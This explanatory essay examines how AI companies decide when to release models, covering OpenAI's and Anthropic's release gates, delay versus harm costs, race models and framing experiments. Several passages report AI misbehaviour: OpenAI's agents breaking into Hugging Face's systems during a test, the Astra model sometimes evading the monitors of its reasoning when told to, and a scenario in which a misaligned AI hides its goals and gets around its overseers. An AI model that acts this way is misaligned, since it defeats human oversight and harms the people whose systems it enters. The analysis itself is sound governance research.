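# How the visible costs of delay and the spread-out costs of harm affect AI release decisions

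## What a release gate decides, and what waiting and releasing can cost

An AI company that has trained a new model must decide when and in what form to release it. A release brings in revenue and gives users a better tool. It can also do damage. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and a chatbot that answers a suicidal user badly can make that person's situation worse. Holding the model back for more testing prevents some of this damage, but the company loses sales while its rivals keep selling. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both had written policies for the most dangerous cases since 2023.

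According to one claim, the people in charge are pushed toward releasing because the losses from waiting are more visible inside the company than the harm from releasing. The losses from waiting are easy to state and easy to blame on someone, while the harm from a release is uncertain, comes later and falls on many people, most of whom will never learn which decision hurt them. The claim may be true, but it may also be that companies release quickly because the losses from waiting really are larger.

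### Who decides, and on what evidence

A *release gate* is a point where someone must approve a model before it can go to users. The *gatekeeper* is the person or body with authority to approve, delay or refuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate checks that the company runs during research, before its own staff use a model, and before the public does. The release gate is the last of these.

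OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure at that gate. It covers three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model crosses the "High" threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new route. If the model has crossed either, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones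 or narrower conditions of release.

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without them; OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but the first and usual gatekeeper is the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue.

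Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues check it for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The report has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for deployment relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models impose much of the danger anyway. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still proceed.

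What reaches the gatekeeper is mostly judgement in words. The claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are that one kind of expected harm is "low", that another danger is "very unlikely", and that some catastrophic harms are "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gave the reason. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on damage to a reactor core, but for AI systems that do not exist yet there are no incidents to study and no statistics from which to estimate a frequency. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both companies.)

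Most of the evidence also comes from the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it has begun to bring in four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine its models and safeguards. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk. OpenAI denies this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

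Astra, an OpenAI model, went through most of the usual outcomes in four weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release and ran more tests. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it was partly writing the standard during the delay. It is now rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough. On one set of tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and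 its predecessor refused 59%, but nobody can convert those rates into the probability of a serious attack.

Two days later OpenAI released Astra, and planned to limit its most advanced cyber functions at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. When testers told it to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, it sometimes could. OpenAI knew this and accepted the remaining risk when it released the model.

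A gatekeeper can also refuse to release one model or all of them. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after release, as OpenAI did with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. This makes a release less final, but it doesn't help people the model has already harmed.

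### Delay cost and harm cost

*Delay cost* is what someone loses because a release comes later. A company may lose sales and see customers sign with a rival, while its staff and computers stay tied up. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% of the computing power used by the monitored activity. These are costs of slower research and of safeguards, and OpenAI did not estimate the cost of postponed sales.

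Society's delay cost is the good that the model would have done during the delay. A customer who switches to a rival costs the company a sale, but society loses almost nothing because the customer still gets a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he joined the field hoping AI would speed up the search for treatments. If it does, delaying a model also delays treatments. Software defenders lose time too. Anthropic adds that if one careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

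*Harm cost* is the expected damage from a release, which is the probability of damage times its size. A delay rarely removes all of it. If a month of testing would cut the expected damage by a tenth, that tenth is the amount to weigh against the cost of the month's delay.

The two costs differ on five properties that bear on how a gatekeeper perceives them.

| | The company's delay cost | Harm cost |
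|---|---|---|
| How well is the size known? | Roughly, from forecasts and past launches | Poorly; there are few or no past cases |
| When does it arrive? | From the first day of waiting | Anywhere from days to years after release |
| Who bears it? | The company, its investors and its staff | Mostly users and strangers; the company pays if courts, regulators or customers make it |
| Can anyone trace it to the decision? | Usually; the decision has a date and a name on it | Seldom; other causes and other people's choices come in between |
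| Does anyone see the cost once it is avoided? | Yes, as revenue from an on-time launch | No |

The bottom row probably matters most. A harm that waiting prevented leaves no record, while a lost customer does. A gatekeeper who averts a disaster by delaying a dangerous model ends the quarter with the same record as one who delays a model that was safe all along. Both records show some lost business and no disaster, so neither the gatekeepers nor whoever decides on their promotion can tell from them which delay was worthwhile.

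Companies can fill in a little of the missing record of what safeguards prevent. During a cyber test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Tests like these give some idea of what a safeguard is worth, but OpenAI could run them only because the harm had already happened once.

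The distinctions in the table's other rows are less clear-cut than they look. A cost that is easy to state may still be poorly measured, and Karnofsky observes that AI companies do not hold back products for a rigorous analysis of their revenue potential either. A forecast of what a month's delay will cost is a guess, but a guess in dollars is easier to convey in a meeting than "somewhat unlikely". The timing can also reverse, since an attacker may use a new model in its first week, while a lost lead may hurt the company for years.

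A larger problem for the claim is that society's losses from delay share nearly all the properties of its losses from harm. The losses from delay are uncertain, come late, and fall on people such as patients who will never know that an earlier model might have helped them. The sharp contrast is between the company's losses, which are easy to see, and the public's, which are hard to see whichever way the decision goes. A gatekeeper who responds only to visible losses therefore won't necessarily release too early from society's point of view, because the company's lost sales may happen to reflect a public loss that nobody is counting.

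Anthropic, at least, acknowledges the pressure to release. It publishes its safety goals to force itself to do work that, in its words, "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is good evidence that insiders notice the conflict, but it doesn't show how often the conflict changes a decision.

### A spread-out harm in numbers

*Spread-out harm* is damage divided among many people, or visible only in statistics, so that few victims can trace it to its cause. Such harm would be hard to detect among ChatGPT's users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society's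 *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the number at about 1.2 million people a week.

The figure does not show that the chatbot caused anyone's distress. Some people in any population this large are suicidal, and some of them will mention it in whatever tool they are using. The count is also rough. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, and compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warned that the estimate might change substantially as its methods improved.

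Estimating harm from this number would require knowing how many of these conversations left the person worse off than they would have been with no chatbot, or with a better one. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards for these conversations by 65%. On a set of deliberately hard test conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91%. The model version therefore affects the answers people get. But OpenAI says that failure rates on hard cases do not carry over to ordinary use, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would give a meaningless number.

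If a hasty release made one in a thousand of these conversations go badly wrong, a rate chosen only for illustration, that would affect 1,200 people a week. Nobody would find them by watching the total, because OpenAI gives its percentage to two decimal places, and at 800 million users the rounding alone could put the count off by 40,000 people in either direction. A single case can become known when a family goes public, as one did with the allegation that ChatGPT guided their teenager to suicide, but the other cases would go unnoticed in the total.

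The gate described above also doesn't cover harm of this kind. OpenAI uses that procedure only for severe harm in its three categories, and it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It handles users' distress through more general safety tests. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and other mental health emergencies to the standard list for new releases only with the October 2025 announcement.

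The estimate is now more than a year old. OpenAI has since released its first report on teenagers' use (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*) and plans a Community Safety Report for 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Neither news story updates the 0.15% figure.

### Three explanations for an early release

Suppose a company releases a model that more testing would have made safer. One possible reason is an *externality*, a harm that falls on people other than the one who decides. The gatekeeper may judge the danger correctly and release anyway, because the company will pay for little of the damage. Another possible reason is *misweighing*, in which the gatekeeper gives the harm less weight than their own aims and information warrant, perhaps because it is vague and far off. This can happen even in a company that pays for all the damage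 it causes. The release may also be a sound judgement, because society would have lost more from waiting than it gained.

Let *R* be the amount by which a delay would reduce the cost of harm, *S* the delay's cost to society and *D* its cost to the company. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the company would bear, and *w* the weight that the gatekeeper gives to that share, where 1 is the correct weight. Waiting is right for society when *R* is greater than *S*. A company that considers only its own costs waits when *w* × *s* × *R* is greater than *D*. An externality means that *s* is below 1, misweighing means that *w* is below 1, and a release is sound when *S* is greater than *R*. More than one of these three conditions can hold at once.

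Whether a gatekeeper's neglect of harm to strangers is an externality or misweighing depends on the gatekeeper's aim. OpenAI describes its mission as making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic aims for benefits that exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large". By these stated aims, both should count harm to strangers in full, and a gatekeeper who neglects it is misweighing. If the aim in practice is profit, the same neglect is an externality.

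A release that went ahead despite a warning is consistent with all three explanations, so a list of such releases cannot show which one is correct. If externality is the explanation, a company's decisions should change when liability, fines or lost customers make harm more or less expensive for it, even if its estimate of the danger stays the same. Internal documents would also support externality if they described the harm accurately and the company released anyway for business reasons.

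One sign of misweighing is a decision that changes when only the presentation of the harm changes, such as when the same expected harm is described with a number instead of an adjective, or as one named victim instead of a percentage. Another sign is a release that predictably hurts the company more than a delay would have, because an externality cannot explain why a company would hurt itself.

The view that a company's release decisions reflect sound judgement would be better supported if reviewers with no stake in the company approved the same releases on the same evidence, or if extra weeks of testing seldom found anything worth fixing. It would be stronger still if rivals released equally capable but less protected models during a delay, since the delay would then have prevented little. OpenAI's framework includes a version of that argument as a *competitor clause*, which lets a company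 relax a safeguard if rivals do not match it. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, say publicly that it is lowering its own requirements, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

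## Models of when a competing company releases too early

Suppose a company has finished a model and could spend four more weeks making it safer. The delay would cost the company $400 million, mostly in sales lost to rivals. It would cost society $150 million, the value of the help people would have had from the model in those weeks. Releasing now carries a 1% chance of an attack or accident that does $100 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The four weeks of work would remove 30% of that risk, reducing the expected harm by $300 million.

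In the symbols introduced earlier, *R* is $300 million, *S* is $150 million and *D* is $400 million. Society would give up $150 million to gain $300 million, so the company should wait. A company that looks only at its own costs may choose differently:

| Situation | Harm reduction the company counts | Its delay cost | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays 10% of any damage | $30 million | $400 million | Release |
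| It pays all of the damage | $300 million | $400 million | Release |
| It pays all of the damage, and rivals wait too | $300 million | $100 million | Wait |
| The same, but the gatekeeper gives unmeasured harm a weight of 0.3 | $90 million | $100 million | Release |

Making the company pay for all the damage does not change its decision. It now counts harm as society would, but it still counts the $300 million in sales that go to rivals as a loss. Economists call this loss a transfer, because the rivals gain what the company loses.

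If the rivals wait too, they cannot take those sales, so the company's delay cost falls to $100 million from late revenue and idle staff. Full liability is now enough to make it wait. A gatekeeper who gives unmeasured harm less than a third of its proper weight will still release, at an expected loss to the company of $200 million. An externality can't explain that choice, since the company pays for all the damage. In the top two rows, however, even a gatekeeper with perfect judgement would release. Misweighing could therefore be common and still change few decisions, as long as lost sales alone are large enough to make the company release.

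Delay also costs society more when every company waits, because customers can't get a rival's new model either. If that cost rose above $300 million, the joint delay would be a mistake, unless the rivals' four weeks of work made their models safer too.

Whether society benefits from the delay depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of disaster. If the chance is 0.4%, four weeks' work is worth only $120 million, less than the $150 million that society loses by waiting, so the company should release. The break-even chance is 0.5%. Nobody can tell a 0.4% chance from a 1% chance for an event that has never happened, especially from a report that describes it as "very unlikely".

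At a 0.4% risk, full liability combined with a joint delay would also make the company wait too long, because it would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. It would weigh $120 million in expected liability against its own $100 million loss from waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives the liability that corrects for this when a company has no rivals: the harm divided by one plus the consumers' benefit per dollar of profit. In the invented case, with society's loss still at $150 million, consumers get 50 cents for each dollar the company makes, so the company should pay two-thirds of the damage. It would then correctly wait at a 1% risk ($200 million against $100 million) and release at 0.4% ($80 million against $100 million).

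### Racing teams and the number of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of care, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much the teams mind losing. At 0, a team is as happy when a rival succeeds as when it succeeds itself, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

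Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a level of care equal to *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity, and *μ* is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, they choose complete safety.

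Information increases the chance of disaster. If each of the two teams learns its own skill, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because weak teams take risks to make up for their weakness. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except in races where teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In those races, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With *μ* at 10 and full enmity, the formula gives a 1.3% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five.

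*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) looks more closely at how the number of companies affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

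Dziuda explained why in an account from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe hits a company whether or not it joined the race, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Extra money always speeds up AGI. In a market with few companies, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe because they spend some of it on safety, but in a crowded market it raises that risk.

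The Chicago model also counters Anthropic's argument that a careful developer who pauses alone only lets careless ones set the pace. In the model, if a company can convince its rivals that it will go slower, they face less pressure and slow down too, but convincing them is difficult.

A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached a different result about the number of competitors. In its model, players keep pushing an unsafe activity further, and all of them are in danger if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. Advice to regulators on whether to allow more AI companies therefore depends on which model is closer to the real industry, and that can't be determined from the models themselves.

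### Being first to market

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models the release date itself. Two companies each develop an AI system that improves quickly at first and then more slowly, and does less harm as it improves. The first company to release gets more than half the market, and neither company pays for any harm. Each would like to release just before the other, so the first release moves earlier until releasing first is worth no more than releasing second with a better system.

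In Qi's numerical example, the first company to release gets 70% of the market. Both companies release at time 0.38, on a scale where the best date for society is 2.64. A company with no rival would wait until 2.40, even though it ignores harm, so nearly all of the hurry comes from the fear of being second. A tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78 because, like full liability in the invented case, it does nothing about sales lost to a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result, also with illustrative numbers. In every case it reports, removing the contest for the prize closes most of the gap between racing and coordination.

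Qi's split between fear and neglect depends on treating quality and safety as the same thing, so that a company improving its product to please customers also makes it safer for strangers without meaning to. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but much less so for a model that finds software flaws, because attackers can do more with it as it improves. A company without rivals might still release such a model far too early.

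Qi also finds that a mandatory delay backfires. If a regulator makes companies wait between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it, they still want to be first, so they announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait. The model comes out on the same date as before, but with less development. In Qi's example, a wait of 0.19 makes a company stop work at 0.19 instead of 0.38, and quality falls from about 0.32 to 0.17.

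This result depends on what Qi calls quality lock-in, meaning that all development stops at the announcement, as when a drug company may not change a drug during official review. Qi acknowledges that if companies can keep working during the wait, the release comes later and the model is better. OpenAI kept testing Astra and working on its safeguards during the delay, so quality lock-in did not apply. Qi prefers a minimum standard that models must reach before release, because companies can't get around it by announcing early. This requires defining and measuring the standard, which Qi notes the EU has struggled to do.

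Competition can also make companies wait too long. Choi and colleagues model two companies that can each release an AI system now, or test it first and release it later. An early release shows everyone whether the system is safe, so a rival with a similar system learns from it without releasing its own. Each company may then hold back and let the other take the risk, even when they would earn more in total if both released.

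In Choi and colleagues' equations, whether companies test before release depends on how likely their models are to be unsafe. Suppose a test catches every unsafe model, two companies' models share the same flaws, the first mover keeps 80% of the market, and liability equals the profit from a safe model. If the models have a 55% chance of being unsafe, both companies release without testing, although both would earn more if they both tested first. At 60%, each skips testing only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out". At 70%, both test. A high enough risk therefore stops this race, provided the company that causes the harm pays for enough of it.

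### When a rival will release anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a model in which even a large risk of catastrophe does not deter players from deploying AGI. Either of two players can deploy, and the first to do so takes nearly the whole prize, but both suffer the same loss if the deployment goes wrong. A player deciding whether to go first compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and the decision depends only on the prize and the cost of the investment.

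Suppose the investment costs $10 billion, deployment has an 80% chance of going safely, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. A player will race to deploy if AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion, but deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than $262.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of a catastrophe widens the region, because it raises the upper figure to $512.5 billion and leaves the lower one unchanged. Tan proposes sharing the prize or imposing a liability that only the player who deployed pays. Unlike the shared cost of a catastrophe, that liability doesn't cancel out when a player compares racing with holding back.

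The cancellation depends on the rival deploying just as soon and just as unsafely. In the invented case, the company's four weeks of work would then prevent nothing, because a rival's model would do the same damage. A gatekeeper who believes this and releases isn't neglecting harm. But the belief may be wrong, and it is convenient for a company that wants to sell a product. OpenAI's competitor clause at least requires the company to check it first.

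A player who thinks its own system is safer has another reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80% and the rival's at 70%, going first seems to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth $100 billion in expectation, ten times the investment, so the player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Both players can reason this way, although at least one of them must be wrong about having the safer system.

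Tan connects this with the unilateralist's curse, an idea from the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg. The original idea doesn't require rivalry or a sense of superiority. Several well-intentioned people can each take an action alone, and each independently guesses whether it does more good than harm. The action happens if even one of them guesses too favourably. If five companies each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 67%. The figure is lower if they all rely on the same tests and make the same mistakes. The curse also works in reverse. If any one of five people inside a company can block a release, the company will hold back too many safe models.

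*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result, even though it assumes companies care only about profit. In its model, two companies continuously adjust how fast they develop AI and can see each other's progress. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, which is slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. If this risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader pauses until either safety research or the other company catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

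A pause helps in this model because a rival that is behind needs time to catch up, so the danger is lower in the meantime. In Tan's model, the rival can deploy immediately. Real companies are probably between these two cases, and closer to Tan's when their AI systems are nearly equal in capability.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model still accept a lot of risk. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. Both do better by slowing down together only if racing brings a risk of disaster equivalent to more than about 10% a year. Society would want them to slow down at a much lower risk, because it would lose far more in a disaster than the two companies' profits.

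### Giving defenders a head start

A company can also release a model to some people before others. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, study a lab whose new model is good at finding software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it.

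Landolt and colleagues estimated how often each step succeeds in a week using a panel of five AI personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all running on GPT-5.1. Their figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, imply that an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to prepare an exploit, while a defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about twelve weeks on average, and the defender finishes first about half the time.

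In Landolt and colleagues' model, giving each new AI model to both sides at once leaves the defenders only slightly better off, and the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos. Defenders benefit more from having the better AI model before the attackers do. For Mythos, the best head start is 24 weeks, which brings the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the panel's estimates at random, some period of early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the trials for each new AI model.

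The lab in this model is unusually public-spirited, because it counts the defenders' losses as its own. It also subtracts the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues couldn't find that cost in public data, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the decision isn't trivial. A higher delay cost shortens the head start. The model leaves out competing labs, but a rival's release would raise the cost of waiting and give attackers another AI model to use.

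In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the chance that a head start works depends on how quickly defenders put protections in place and how quickly attackers find an equally useful model elsewhere. If the head start lasts a year and both sides need six months on average, the paper's formula gives defenders about an even chance of finishing first. If attackers need only one month, the chance drops to one in seven, and most of what is lost by delaying brings no benefit.

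### What the gatekeeper gets paid for

These models treat a company as one person. In practice an employee makes the decision, and that employee's rewards may differ from the company's interests. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers by test scores, the pupils practise for tests and learn less of what isn't tested. The employer may do better to pay a flat salary or give the unmeasured task to someone else.

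Suppose the gatekeeper in the invented case gets a bonus of 0.1% of sales. A delay that loses $400 million in sales costs the gatekeeper $400,000. The delay also reduces expected damage by $300 million, but the gatekeeper earns nothing for that, because a disaster that didn't happen leaves no record. Releasing is therefore the sensible choice for the gatekeeper, even if the company will have to pay for all the damage.

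From outside, this looks the same as misweighing, because the company acts as if *w* were far below 1, even though the gatekeeper may fully understand the danger. Unlike with misweighing, better information about harm wouldn't help, but changing the gatekeeper's pay might. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating the tasks, which at a company like OpenAI would mean taking the release decision away from the chief executive.

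### The case against delaying public release

In the invented case, delay costs society $150 million, but that figure could easily be too low. If a new model were worth 38 cents more than the old one to each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users over four weeks, a delay would cost them more than $300 million, and society should release the new model even at a 1% risk of disaster. No user would notice or complain about losing 38 cents. Much of the loss might also be more serious, such as a software flaw that stays unfixed for an extra month.

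AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in the summer of 2026, argues that delaying a release may not reduce the danger at all, because a company can use the new model to build the next one while the public waits. It advises against such delays unless the company also slows its development and its own use of the model. When it was written, Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for four months without releasing it publicly.

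The argument is that the danger can arise before public release. If an AI with bad goals does most of the work of building its successor, it can pass those goals on. By the time anyone considers releasing the successor, it may be able to hide its goals or get around the people who want to stop it. A safety check before public release would then come too late, and the decision that mattered would be the earlier one to use AI for research. Meanwhile, the growing gap between what the company has and what the public has seen makes it harder for governments and outside researchers to react, and leaves a few people in control of the most powerful systems.

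A wider gap makes *S* larger and could even make *R* negative, if four weeks of delay left the world less safe. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to the worry about hidden progress. When companies in the model can conceal new capabilities until release, restraint becomes harder to keep up, because one company can build a lead before the other can respond.

AI Futures Notes gives several good replies. Delay probably does reduce the danger from criminals and terrorists in the short run. Public release lets other developers use the model for their own research or copy its abilities, which speeds up the whole race. AI Futures Notes calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing. A delayed release may also be a first step toward slowing development. AI Futures Notes guesses that the benefits of release are larger overall, but is "far from confident".

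The case is strongest when a company delays release but continues its usual work internally. It is weaker when the danger comes from users, as with a chatbot that gives bad answers to people in distress. Holding that model back for another month protects the public and has little effect on who builds the next one. The case also bears on liability, because a company that pays only for harm from public releases has no reason to be more careful with a model it keeps for itself.

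### The missing numbers

The advantage of being first is probably the most important number in these models, but none of them measures it. Qi, for example, assumes that the first company gets 70% of the market. Solving Qi's equation with 55% instead moves the release from 0.38 to 1.05, and using 90% moves it to 0.08. Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect an advantage, such as data from early users and the difficulty of switching products, but they also say its strength may vary by use.

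Close release dates don't show how large the advantage is either. Qi points out that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models in November 2025, and takes this as confirmation of the race. It may be, but the companies also buy similar chips and sell to the same customers, so they might have finished their models at about the same time without a race.

The amount of danger that an extra week of work removes is just as uncertain. Qi and Tan both assume that each week helps a little less than the one before. But real testing may find nothing for three weeks and a serious flaw in the fourth. A gatekeeper deciding whether to grant another month would need to know how often that happens.

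The models also leave out *w*, the weight that gatekeepers give to harm. A company in these models may ignore damage to other people, but it doesn't misjudge damage to itself, and it can still release too early. To find out whether people give less weight to a cost because nobody has measured it, researchers have to observe their choices.

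## Experiments and interviews on weighing measured against unmeasured costs

People give a fact more weight in a decision when it appears as a number. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Does counting change what counts?*, which reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which of the two attributes to show as a number, and showed the other in words, as a row of symbols or as a partly filled bar. They registered their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

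One choice was between a $400 hotel with a rating of 5 and a $100 hotel with a rating of 3. When the ratings were numbers and the prices were rows of dollar signs, 51.6% of people chose the expensive hotel. When the prices were numbers and the ratings were rows of stars, only 33.0% did. The same thing happened in all eight of the main experiments:

| Option | Share choosing it when its strong point was a number | Share choosing it when its weak point was a number |
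|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a better rating and a higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with better management and worse calculus grades | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site that is better connected and less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee who is likelier to advance and likelier to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker who is better at a maths game and worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
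| Charity with better finances and a worse culture score (in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| The same charity (US national sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% |
| Park project with more benefit and less efficiency | 84.1% | 75.0% |

The promotion experiment, in the fourth row, also tested what people choose when both attributes are in the same form. Participants could see a key that translated the words into numbers, such as "almost certain" into 95% and "likely" into 70%. With both attributes in numbers, 27.9% chose the employee who was more likely to advance. With both in words, 32.7% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choices moved away from this level only when one attribute was in numbers and the other in words.

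In the experiment with the maths game, participants hired a real worker and earned five cents for each trivia question that the worker had answered correctly. The worker with the better maths score was the right choice, because maths scores predicted trivia scores better than angles scores did. Of the people who saw the angles scores as numbers, 45.5% hired the wrong worker, compared with 33.5% of those who saw the maths scores as numbers. The angles group also earned 6% less on average. Seeing the maths scores as numbers pushed people toward the right worker, so a number does damage only when it draws attention away from something more important.

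Chang and colleagues propose that choices shift toward the numerical attribute because numbers are easier to compare. To test this, they replaced the scores of 75/100 and 25/100 in the park experiment with 51/68 and 23/92, which are the same fractions in an awkward form. The shift disappeared, and choices moved slightly the other way (72.7% against 78.4%). The effect was also weaker among people who said they were uncomfortable with numbers, though actual skill with numbers made no detectable difference.

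Several other explanations had little support. People did not consider an attribute more important because it was a number, and a range such as "$25 to $45" had as strong an effect as an exact figure. The effect also remained when participants had to wait ten seconds, a delay meant to encourage them to think. Chang and colleagues suspect that the effect may weaken or reverse when putting a number on something feels distasteful, as in some moral choices, but they did not test this. A choice between sales and lives might be such a case.

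### A launch memo with dollars on one side

Suppose a gatekeeper reads in a memo that waiting four weeks will cost $400 million and that a serious attack is "very unlikely". Based on Chang and colleagues' results, more gatekeepers would approve the release than if both costs were given in dollars or both in words. If the shift were as large as in the promotion experiment, approvals might rise from about 30% to 44%. The rise would come from gatekeepers who were nearly undecided, since few people with a strong view would change it over the wording.

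These experiments are good evidence that people misweigh costs in this way, because one sign of misweighing is a decision that changes when only the presentation does. They don't show how large the misweighing is at an AI company. Chang and colleagues measured how many people switched options, which can't be converted into *w*, the weight a gatekeeper gives to harm. In the invented case with full liability and a joint delay, *w* would have to fall below a third to change the decision.

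Unlike the experiments, the memo also has no key explaining what its probability phrases mean. In the invented case, "very unlikely" could describe either a risk that justifies waiting or one that doesn't. A gatekeeper who gives the phrase little weight may be reacting to a real lack of information that participants with a key did not face.

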